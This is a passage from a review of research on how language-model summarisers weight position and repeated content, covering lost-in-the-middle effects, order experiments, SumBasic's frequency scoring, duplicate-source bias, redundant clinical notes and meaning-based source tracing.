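The documents in ArXiv and PubMed are sections of a single scientific paper. The middle sections tend to hold methods and results, with many details that a summariser can get wrong, whereas introductions and conclusions state the main claims plainly. This difference in content could produce a U shape even if position had no effect. To separate the effects of content and position, Wan and colleagues reordered the input to GPT-4o, placing the documents most similar to the reference summary at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table gives the faithfulness of the resulting summaries, in per cent.

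| | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The paper's abstract states that models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle. Faithfulness was lower for the middle than for both the beginning and the end on only two of the five datasets, and on MultiNews the difference was just 1.0 to 1.6 points. Multi-XScience gives better evidence, with a drop of about six points for the middle. On ArXiv and PubMed, the middle was the best position, although the differences were also small and moving a paper's sections disrupts its argument. The U shape on scientific papers may therefore be due more to the content of the middle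 sections than to their position. The largest effect was on SummHay, where faithfulness was 22 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first.

Length may explain part of this variety. When the team added documents to the input one at a time, faithfulness on ArXiv and PubMed first fell and then recovered. They suggest that models shift their focus to later documents once the input is long enough, which would fit the result on SummHay.

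None of the remedies tried with GPT-4o worked well. Asking it to focus on the first or last documents made it more faithful to those documents. Asking it to focus on the middle improved faithfulness to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm, a news dataset with ten articles per input. On PubMed, however, asking it to focus on the first documents improved faithfulness to the middle document more than asking it to focus on the middle. More elaborate methods lowered faithfulness on every dataset. These included merging separate summaries, updating a running summary, and combining summaries generated from every possible order of the documents. With the running summary, GPT-4o tended either to keep what it had written about the first document or to replace it with material from the last.

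### Three articles in six orders

A smaller experiment from December 2025 has a cleaner design for testing selection. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 120 American news articles about abortion and grouped them into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash every set in all six possible orders and asked each time for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

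Every article appears in each position equally often, so differences in content cannot produce an overall preference for one position. Because the model is instructed to represent all sides fairly in the overview, the order in which they appear should not matter.

Ma measured how closely each overview resembled each of its three sources, using three scores. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, BERTScore compares words by meaning using a language model's internal representations, and SummaC estimates whether the source supports the overview's statements. The effect size is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a score that position accounts for.

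| η² for position | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| SummaC | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

Only the BERTScore effects were statistically significant. An article scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when placed first than when placed second or third, and the scores for second and third place did not differ. The summaries therefore favoured the first article but not the last, even though the inputs were far shorter than those in the long-document studies.

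Ma interprets the result as the model adopting the vocabulary and argument of whichever article comes first. This is plausible, but no score in the experiment measures framing directly. The results also do not show that more facts from the first article entered the overview, since neither shared wording nor factual support changed detectably. The experiment covers one model and one contested topic. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) extends the question to models that summarise several videos.

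### Where models find their evidence

Asking a model to quote its evidence also shows what it selects. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) gave models a question about a long text and asked for a summary with supporting passages copied from the source. The texts were stories, legal documents, research papers and synthetic collections of news and conversations, with average lengths from 5,200 to 93,000 tokens. The researchers tested three small Llama models (versions 3.1 and 3.2), Mistral Nemo, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini, all from late 2023 and 2024.

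All the models drew their evidence unevenly from the sources, and GPT-4o mini took a large share from near the beginning. But the content of the reference summaries was spread evenly through the sources, except in the legal documents, where it lay towards the end. This comparison is suggestive but not exact, because Wright and colleagues located the models' evidence by matching strings of text and the reference content by similarity of meaning. The models also quoted inaccurately. Only 11% of GPT-4o mini's quotations matched the source exactly, although in 96% at least half the text matched.

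To improve on this, the team generated 2,352 artificial documents, each made of separate sections, with questions, summaries and the correct evidence. They then fine-tuned every model except GPT-4o mini in two ways, with the sections in their natural order and with them shuffled. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the trade-off.

| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled |
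|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence copied exactly, all datasets (%) | 43.9 | 78.4 | 54.5 |
| Relevance of evidence, stories (0–100) | 17.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Relevance of summary, stories (1–5) | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.59 |

Training in order produced the best evidence but did little to spread it more evenly through the source. Shuffled training did spread it more evenly, especially for this model and Llama 3.2 3B, but lowered its quality. Mixtral was an exception, as shuffled training gave it more relevant evidence on three of the four datasets. BanditSum, the news extractor that Grenander and colleagues trained on shuffled articles, also did worse on articles in normal order. For the language models, though, the summaries themselves were rated much the same after either kind of training.

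### How much of the effect remains in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now two or three years old. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) covers much newer ones, but it tests question answering. It repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 20 documents per question, placing the one that contained the answer at five different positions, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

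In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap of more than 20 points in 2023 was measured on different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large decline. With 500 questions, a two-point gap between the best and worst of five positions could be mostly chance. Some larger gaps remain in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, and most models' curves still have a visible U shape.

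Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering gave more even results across positions. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with such reasoning. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Some of the apparent failure to use the middle of the prompt may therefore be difficulty in telling a good source from a distracting one.

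Studies have also found patterns other than the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) tested retrieval from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end. On long inputs, they often retrieved facts better from the middle than from the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that the size and direction of the bias vary with the model, the length of the input and the task.

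Summarisation may not have improved as much as question answering, because a model writing a summary has to decide which facts matter, rather than look for what a question specifies. A model might find any fact on request, wherever it appears in the input, and still tend to leave out facts from the middle when summarising. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest summariser in the experiments above, showed a modest preference for the first article even when given only three.

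### Two proposed causes

Researchers have looked for the cause of these preferences in the models' design. One possible cause is that models give a large share of their attention to the first tokens of an input, whatever those tokens mean. Another is positional encoding, which gives a model information about word order.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the first to causal masking, a rule in most language models that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an input has four tokens, and each draws equally on every token it can see. After one layer, the fourth token depends 25% on each of the four. In the second layer, it draws on tokens that have already drawn on earlier ones, so it depends 52% on the first token, 27% on the second, 15% on the third and 6% on itself. The first token's share grows with each further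 layer, and Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone it approaches 100%.

The widely used rotary positional encoding favours recent text instead, because the attention between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. On this account, the mask favours the start of the input and the encoding favours the end, while neither favours the middle.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U shape does not need positional encoding. In a real network, residual connections add each layer's result to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. In the four-token example, if half of each token's content passes through each layer unchanged, the fourth token ends up depending 26% on the first, 19% on the second, 16% on the third and 39% on itself, which is already a small U. Chowdhury derives the general formula and checks it on an untrained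 Qwen2 network with 24 layers, a small model of a 2024 design. The influence of each input token on the last one followed the predicted curve almost exactly, and removing the rotary encoding made no real difference. A trained version of the same network kept the overall shape.

Chowdhury measures influence on the last token, which is not the same as use in a summary, and does not claim to measure what a model can retrieve. In the untrained network, only the very last token shows the rise in influence at the end. In the prompts of Ravaut and colleagues, that token was part of the instruction, so this rise alone cannot explain why models drew on the last tenth of the text. Training must contribute, and the small gaps in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that it can also offset much of whatever tendency the design creates.

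## Whether repeated content gets more weight than it deserves

Designers of multi-document summarisers have long treated repetition as a sign of importance. *Learning Document-Level Semantic Properties from Free-Text Annotations* (2014) calls this a common assumption and presents a system that keeps only the properties a plurality of reviewers mention, which filters out rare or mistaken opinions. The assumption holds when writers independently mention the same thing, but not when they copy one another, and it may not be possible to tell from the text alone which happened.

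### Choosing sentences by counting words

Nenkova and Vanderwende published SumBasic in 2005. It builds an extractive summary from word counts alone, in steps that Vanderwende, Suzuki and colleagues describe in *Beyond SumBasic*:

1. For each content word w, compute p(w) = n/N, where n is the number of times the word occurs in the input and N is the total number of content words.
2. Score each sentence by the average p(w) of its words.
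3. Find the word with the highest probability, and pick the best-scoring sentence that contains it.
4. Square the probability of every word in the chosen sentence.
5. Return to step 2 until the summary is long enough.

The case for this rule comes from how people summarise. Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, examined 30 sets of about ten news articles, each with 100-word summaries by four people. Across the sets, 95% of the five most frequent content words appeared in at least one of the four summaries. On average, words that all four people used occurred 31 times in the articles, and words that none used occurred twice.

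Two texts can share words without sharing facts, so the team also used 11 sets in which annotators had marked each fact, regardless of its wording. The result was almost the same. Of the five most frequent facts, 96% appeared in at least one human summary, and the number of times the articles mentioned a fact correlated at 0.64 with the number of people who included it.

These are correlations, though, and as with position, a fact's importance could explain both why it is mentioned often and why it is selected. Nobody changed the number of mentions and asked for new summaries. People also differ in how closely they follow frequency. Nenkova and colleagues scored ten human writers and 16 automatic systems on how closely the word frequencies in their summaries matched those in the input. People received the five highest scores and also the lowest, which went to a writer who seemed to be trying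 to cover every topic, even those the articles mentioned once.

Still, frequency alone worked well. On news from a 2004 competition, only one of the 16 systems entered did significantly better than the team's own version of the method.

### One sentence pasted twice

A small example shows how SumBasic treats a duplicate. Suppose the input is three headlines: "Council closes bridge Monday", "Library extends summer hours" and "Team wins regional final". Each has four content words and no word occurs twice, so N = 12 and every word has a probability of 1/12. The average for each headline is also 1/12, so all three tie.

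Adding a second copy of the library headline raises N to 16. Each library word now occurs twice, so its probability is 2/16, or 1/8, while the probability of each word in the other two headlines falls to 1/16. The library headline now scores twice as much as either of the others, so a one-sentence summary will be about the library, even though the input contains no new information.

SumBasic limits the extra weight of repeated content by squaring the probability of each word in a sentence it has picked. Once it has picked the library headline, the probability of each library word drops from 1/8 to 1/64, below the 1/16 of the others. The second copy now ranks last, and the next pick is the bridge or team headline. Vanderwende and colleagues justify the squaring by treating p(w) as the probability that a word appears in the summary, so that its square approximates the probability that the word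 appears twice.

This protection fails once there are six copies of the library headline. With k copies, N = 4k + 8. After the first pick, each library word has a probability of (k/(4k + 8))², against 1/(4k + 8) for the other words, so the library headline is picked again when k² is greater than 4k + 8. The 2006 version avoids this by cutting the probability of used words to 0.0001 instead of squaring it. Nenkova and colleagues found 3 repeated facts in ten of that version's summaries, and 13 when they left out the cut.

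Both versions stop the summary from repeating itself. Neither takes away the advantage that the duplicate gave the library headline in the first round.

A pasted copy and a second newspaper's independent report would produce the same word counts. Statisticians have a formula for the difference in their value, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, the reports together are worth

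k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reports are worth 3 if their errors are unrelated, 1.5 if ρ is 0.5, and just 1 if they are copies. The formula concerns the accuracy of estimates, not importance, but the reasoning carries over to newsrooms that make their own decisions and sites that reprint one agency report. SumBasic treats every mention as independent when it makes its first pick.

### Why language models may favour repeated text

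Training a language model to predict text can give it a preference for repeated material that nobody programmed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability the network gave each word of the next copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

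They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the words became more probable, even in the random strings. The average probability kept rising with each further copy, then levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Xu and colleagues call this a self-reinforcement effect and suggest that the network has learned a shortcut of finding the same words earlier in the text and copying whatever came next. People almost never repeat sentences this way, and only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia collection repeat the one before.

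To counter the effect, the team fine-tuned the network on repeated sentences with a penalty for each word:

−log(1 − |P(n) − λP(n − 1)|)

P(n) is the word's probability in the nth repetition. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is smallest when this probability halves with each repetition. The penalty made the generated text much less repetitive, and on CNN/DailyMail the method produced better summaries than the alternatives tested.

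The CNN/DailyMail summarisation test examines repetition in the summary rather than in the source. In the main experiment, the model continues a text in which identical sentences directly follow one another. In a summariser's input, the copies might be pages apart, and an instruction usually stands between the source and the summary. The same shortcut could make a repeated source sentence easier to copy, much as the copying mechanism of See and colleagues adds up the attention on every occurrence of a word. The experiment shows how a repetition effect might arise in a summariser, but it doesn't establish that one does.

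### A second copy against a second source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separate the two factors that are mixed together in word counts. They tested how 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions from conflicting sources.

Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event, identical except for one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and checked that both versions were plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. It had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

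They then credited the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities moved:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual.

The next tests set a government agency's claim against one from social media, and the researchers added support for the social media claim in three ways. The table gives the average change in source preference across the models, in percentage points, and the source the models preferred afterwards.

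| Support for the social media claim | Average change | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 | Social media |

A second user's support is at least some evidence for a claim, while a second copy from the same user adds none. Yet naming a second user changed the preference by only 6 points, and showing a second copy changed it by 30. Nearly all of the apparent preference for the majority view was therefore a response to repeated text. Repetition also increased the preference for a claim with no source, which was still preferred to a claim with a named source.

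Schuster and colleagues first tried to fix this by prompting the model to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This helped, reducing the effect of a duplicate more than the effect of a true majority, but in most cases it was too weak to restore the original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning worked better. They used two versions of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. The first, the teacher, stayed as it was and saw each pair of tables without repetition. The second, the student, learned from two comparisons with the teacher:

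loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The larger term trains the student to answer as if the duplicate were not there, and the smaller term preserves its other preferences. Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users.

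Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2%. The largest drop, from 45.9 points to 9.6, came in conflicts between a government agency and a claim with no source, where the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In conflicts between a government agency and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

The bias in these tests is large and consistent, but the setting makes it easy to produce. The duplicates were exact, and the models had to pick a side without reasoning first, whereas a summary can report that two sources disagree. The researchers note that deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well as their training here, though real documents are harder to clean up. They do not know whether the training would carry over to other tasks.

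### When ignoring repetition is the mistake

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on models from late 2026, using a task where the right answer can be calculated exactly. Two sources each produce three reports on whether a hidden fact is true, and each report is correct 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much the reports from one source depended on each other, from not at all to exact copies. They gave the model the relevant numbers and had it estimate the probability that the fact was true.

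Counting each source once is correct when its reports are exact copies, but it discards good evidence when their errors are independent, because three agreeing reports from one source should then count as three.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When errors were independent, both matched the rule's answer in all 744 trials, which made them less accurate. Their answers had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent but better when the reports were copies, so it had probably been counting copies as extra evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent trials and still improved slightly.

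*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of repeated evidence depends on the state of the model receiving it, and reports signs that models are sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. Neither work involves summaries, but a summariser trained or told to disregard all repetition could make the same error with news by treating three newsrooms' separate decisions to report an arrest as one.

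### Does repetition make a claim seem more important?

The experiments on conflicting sources were about which claim to accept, but a summariser mainly has to decide which content matters, so ratings of importance are more relevant. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) collected such ratings in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* The title refers to two psychological effects. In the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In the mere exposure effect, familiarity also raises other ratings, such as liking.

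The researchers told a model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. With 100 statements and many combinations of posts, this produced about 336,000 ratings. The table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

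| Rating | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +1.01 | +0.98 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +1.18 | +0.61 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.53 | +0.08 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.38 | +0.70 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

The effect of repetition differed across the four models, so the results do not support a general claim about language models. Repetition raised rated importance by more than a point in Qwen, lowered it slightly in Llama and left it unchanged in GPT-5-nano. All the differences are statistically significant except those for truth and importance in GPT-5-nano.

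In the models where repetition raised importance ratings, it raised those of trivial statements most. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a statement's rating after repetition from its rating when new. At the higher of two randomness settings, the line for Gemma predicts that repetition raises a rating of 2 by about 2 points and lowers a rating of 6 by about 0.2. If a summariser judged importance this way, repetition would make it harder to distinguish important statements from trivial ones.

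The design compares statements shown to the model five times with statements never shown to it, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a single exposure. This matters here because every sentence in a summariser's input gets at least one exposure. Comparing the repeated statements with the 15 that appeared once would have been closer to the question. The models were also small, and the posts around a statement accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself.

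### Few direct tests on summarisers

None of the work described so far measures how a duplicate in the source affects what a summariser selects, and few studies do. The clearest test is in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022), which studies summarisation when a search engine must first find the documents. The researchers imitated several kinds of search error by altering the input, including by adding duplicate documents. They used five datasets of news, medical studies and scientific papers. Most of their summarisers were fine-tuned models of the time, such as PRIMERA and PEGASUS.

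The summarisers were insensitive to duplicates but highly sensitive to irrelevant documents. This is the best available evidence against a strong repetition effect in summarisation, and it contrasts sharply with the results on conflicting tables. The difference may be because articles about the same event mostly agree, so there is little conflict for a duplicate to influence.

However, "insensitive" here refers to summary quality, measured by ROUGE and BERTScore against a human-written reference, and these scores can stay stable when the selection of content changes. Suppose a set contains five articles about a flood, and someone adds a second copy of the one that dwells on insurance costs. The summary might now spend an extra sentence on insurance and drop one about the rescue. If the reference mentions both, the score would barely change. In the same tests, summarisers were also insensitive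 to document order, but Ma's experiment with three articles in six orders, which compared each summary with its sources, detected an effect of order.

A direct test would compare how often summaries include a fact when its passage appears once in the input and when it appears twice. No published study seems to have done this for current models. The comparison is hard to control because a second copy also changes the input's length and the position of other content. Saliency measures are not an easy substitute, because deleting one copy of a fact leaves the other in place.

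### When frequency is part of the message

In opinion summaries, how often a view is mentioned is useful information. If 70 of 100 hotel guests complain about noise, a summary that gives the noise the same emphasis as one guest's dislike of the curtains would mislead readers. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) therefore want a summary to reflect how often each view occurs. They prompt the model to first work out how many of the reviews or posts express each view, and then write a summary that matches those frequencies.

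The method helps some models and hurts others. One measure compares the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the source, and lower is better. Counting first improved it from 30.8 to 27.3 for GPT-4o-mini, but worsened it from 28.0 to 33.9 for the smaller of two Llama models and from 28.4 to 29.5 for GPT-4o. When the prompts with and without counting both told the model to think step by step, counting first helped GPT-3.5 (34.8 to 30.7) and GPT-4o-mini (30.2 to 25.9). Perhaps small models that count badly produce worse summaries when they rely on their counts than when they don't count at all.

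These measures assume proportional representation, meaning opinions should take up the same share of the summary as of the source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that this rewards redundancy. If most reviews are positive and make the same two points, a summary can match the proportions only by repeating those points or leaving out some of the complaints.

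Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks how many documents each summary sentence covers. One sentence about good battery life covers every review that praises the battery. The measure splits the summary into simple statements and uses a language model to estimate the probability that each review supports each statement. It then compares the averages for different groups of reviews:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − p(k)|

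K is the number of groups, p(k) is the average probability that a statement covers a review in group k, and p is the same average over all reviews. A value of zero means perfect fairness.

For example, a watch might have eight reviews, of which six praise the battery, one complains about the strap and one complains about the screen. A summary with one sentence on each topic covers each review in exactly one of its three sentences, so p, p(positive) and p(negative) are all 1/3 and EC is zero. But the summary is not proportionally representative, because two of its three sentences are negative while three-quarters of the reviews are positive.

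In this example, both measures miss how common each opinion is. A reader who saw only "The battery lasts well. The strap broke. The screen scratched." would get a poor impression of a watch that most buyers liked. The summary needs to state that most reviewers praised the battery. Li and colleagues point out that language models can do this with words such as "most" and "a few", which is hard to do with sentences copied from the source. On this view, repetition should affect how the summary describes a point more than how many sentences the point gets.

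The team chose 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the new measure, Equal Coverage, disagreed with proportional representation, and asked three people to judge each one. Their judgements matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8.

The team then applied a companion measure, Coverage Parity, to 13 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This measure checks whether a model over-represents the same group across many summaries. On Amazon reviews, almost all the models over-represented whichever sentiment dominated the input. In Claude 3 Haiku's summaries, for example, coverage of negative reviews was 0.038 above average when most reviews were negative and 0.029 below average when most were positive. GPT-3.5, however, slightly over-represented negative reviews even in mostly positive sets.

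This result comes from summarisation and fits the idea that repeated content gets extra weight. But the researchers compared different sets of reviews instead of adding copies to the same set. The effect could also be reasonable, because a 50-word summary has to leave out some points, and readers usually most want to keep the ones that many reviewers share. A sentence about a shared point covers many reviews at once, so it raises the coverage of the larger group.

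### Copied text in clinical notes

Hospital records are the opposite case, because much of their repetition comes from doctors and nurses pasting text from earlier notes into new ones. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites a study in which 78% of the information in handover notes and 54% of that in progress notes was redundant. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that the median redundancy of notes at one medical centre rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In 2018 staff typed only 29.4% of the text directly, and the rest came from copying or templates.

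Counting authors instead of mentions does not solve the problem. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* reports that 45.9% of duplicate text came from a note by a different author. When three doctors' notes contain the same sentence, all three may have examined the patient and agreed, or two may have pasted what the first had written.

In *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects summarisation. They collected records of 109,726 hospital stays, with an average of 19 notes each. They used the paragraph in which a clinician describes the course of the stay at discharge as the reference summary. 23% of the sentences in the notes were exact repeats of an earlier one.

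LexRank, which ranks sentences by their similarity to the others and so rewards repetition, does well on most kinds of text. On these records it scored 0.18 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.17 for choosing sentences at random and 0.27 for an extractor trained on the records. The team had already barred every method from selecting the same sentence twice, so duplicates in the output do not fully explain LexRank's low score. Much of the repeated text was names, dates and imported data of little use in a summary. LexRank also favoured very long sentences, many of them lists pasted from elsewhere.

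Yet when Adams and colleagues counted medical concepts, such as diagnoses, drugs and procedures, those mentioned more often in the notes were clearly more likely to appear in the clinician's summary. Staff mention a serious condition repeatedly because they keep treating it. Counting concepts instead of similar sentences removes some of the administrative clutter, though a copied paragraph still inflates the count of every concept in it.

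Copying complicates even this finding. Clinicians usually copy the opening of the discharge summary from an earlier note, so some concepts may be frequent in the notes and present in the summary simply because people kept pasting the same sentence. This makes the reference summary a doubtful guide to how much weight repetition deserves.

In later work by the same researcher, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024), fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Zephyr, two small language models, left out important medical concepts and invented others. Adams's system uses a separate classifier, rather than the language model, to group the different names for each concept and judge whether the concept belongs in the summary. The language model then plans each sentence around the chosen concepts, which improved both coverage and accuracy.

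## The case that models select by content

Ravaut and colleagues traced summaries to their sources mainly by matching words. If a model paraphrases a sentence from the middle of a report, few words will match, so the middle can look neglected even though the model used it. Even a correctly measured preference for the opening may not be a fault, since news articles tend to put their main facts first.

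Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) make both arguments in *Not Lost After All*, using a better way of tracing sources and an experiment that moves content around. They conclude that the reported patterns are mostly "rational adaptations to document structure and content". Other researchers have added evidence by comparing what models select with what people consider important.

### Tracing sources by meaning

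Rahimi and colleagues trace sources with a cross-encoder, a neural network that reads two sentences together and scores how similar they are in meaning. A more common method turns each sentence into a list of numbers separately and then compares the lists. That is faster, but two sentences on the same topic can look alike even when they state different facts. The team used an existing cross-encoder and did not train it further on summaries. For each summary sentence, the procedure is:

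1. Score the summary sentence against every sentence in the source.
2. Rank the source sentences by score, find the largest drop between neighbours in the ranking, and discard everything below it.
3. Of the sentences that remain, keep those scoring above μ + 0.5σ, where μ is the mean of all the scores and σ is their standard deviation.
4. If no sentence passes, keep the one with the highest score.

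Suppose a summary sentence scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 against the five sentences of a short article. The largest drop comes after 0.8, so only the two highest-scoring sentences remain. The mean is 0.46 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the threshold is about 0.62 and both sentences pass. The threshold depends on the scores because a heavily rewritten sentence may score low even against its true source, which a fixed threshold would miss.

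One example from XSum is the summary "High profile Liberal Democrats have lost three strongholds in the Highlands and Islands." Matching word pairs traced it to a sentence urging the Liberal Democrats to hold their heads high, which shares little with the summary except the party's name. The cross-encoder traced it to a sentence about the party's defeat in Scotland, which human annotators had also marked as a source.

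### How well the tracing matches human judgement

The annotations come from Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*. They hired experts to mark which sentences of a news article contributed to its summary. Some summaries were human references, and the rest came from PEGASUS, a fine-tuned summariser. In the table, precision is the share of a method's picked sentences that the annotators also marked. Distance measures how much the positions of the picked sentences, as a group, differ from those of the marked sentences, so lower is better.

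| | XSum precision | CNN/DailyMail precision | XSum distance | CNN/DailyMail distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching word pairs | 50% | 59% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 69% | 72% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Cross-encoder | 78% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Half of the sentences that word matching picked on XSum were wrong, which is a good reason to distrust position curves built on it. It also gave too little weight to the openings of articles and too much to the endings. If it errs the same way elsewhere, correcting the errors should flatten the rise at the end of a U-shaped curve but also make lead bias look stronger.

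One gap in the validation is that Rahimi and colleagues report precision but not recall, the share of the true sources that a method finds. In the Liberal Democrats example, the annotators had marked two sentences, one of them the first in the article. The cross-encoder missed that one and found only the other, so its precision was 100% but its recall was 50%. A method that often missed opening sentences would make selections seem to come from later in the article than they did. The low distances suggest that this was not a large problem on these articles.

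The team also compared four ways of setting the threshold on these same annotations, then reported the best one's precision, 78%, as the validation result. The other three had a precision of 65% to 71%, so the 78% may be slightly too high. The comparison omits the method that Suhara and Alikaniotis found best on XSum, which removes a source sentence and measures how much less probable the summary becomes.

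The annotated articles average only 10 to 12 sentences, so they are weak evidence about tracing in a scientific paper with hundreds of sentences. Suhara and Alikaniotis also dropped every summary that the annotators could not reconstruct from the article, which left 1,211 of 2,000 pairs. For XSum, 52% of the human references failed this check. Such a summary has no complete set of source sentences, but step 4 of the procedure always assigns it at least one. The positions that Rahimi and colleagues report for XSum references are therefore doubtful.

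### Later selections than the human references

The study tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and four small open models, all released between March 2023 and September 2024. They summarised 1,000 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and 819 SAMSum chats. The table gives the average position of the source sentences, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
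| Human references | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Every model drew more on the first half of the text than on the second, but the difference was smaller than in the references. An average can miss a U shape, because extra selections at both ends cancel out, but Rahimi and colleagues also divided the texts into five sections. Models typically took 7–12% less from the first section than the references did, and 5–9% more from the middle and later ones. So on short texts, these models did not exaggerate the human preference for the opening, whereas Ravaut and colleagues had found that models did so on most of their datasets.

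Rahimi and colleagues describe the later selections as "rational information seeking", but that doesn't follow from the averages. A program that picked sentences at random would average 0.5 and look the most balanced. Showing that the models selected by content would require evidence that the later sentences belonged in the summaries.

A study of novels gives another reason to doubt the interpretation. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels and compared the results with Wikipedia's plot summaries. To match summary sentences to their source chapters, they gave a language model one chapter at a time and asked which sentences described it. On four novels annotated by experts, this method had an F1 score of 80, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong matches. Matching by comparing sentence and chapter vectors scored 25.

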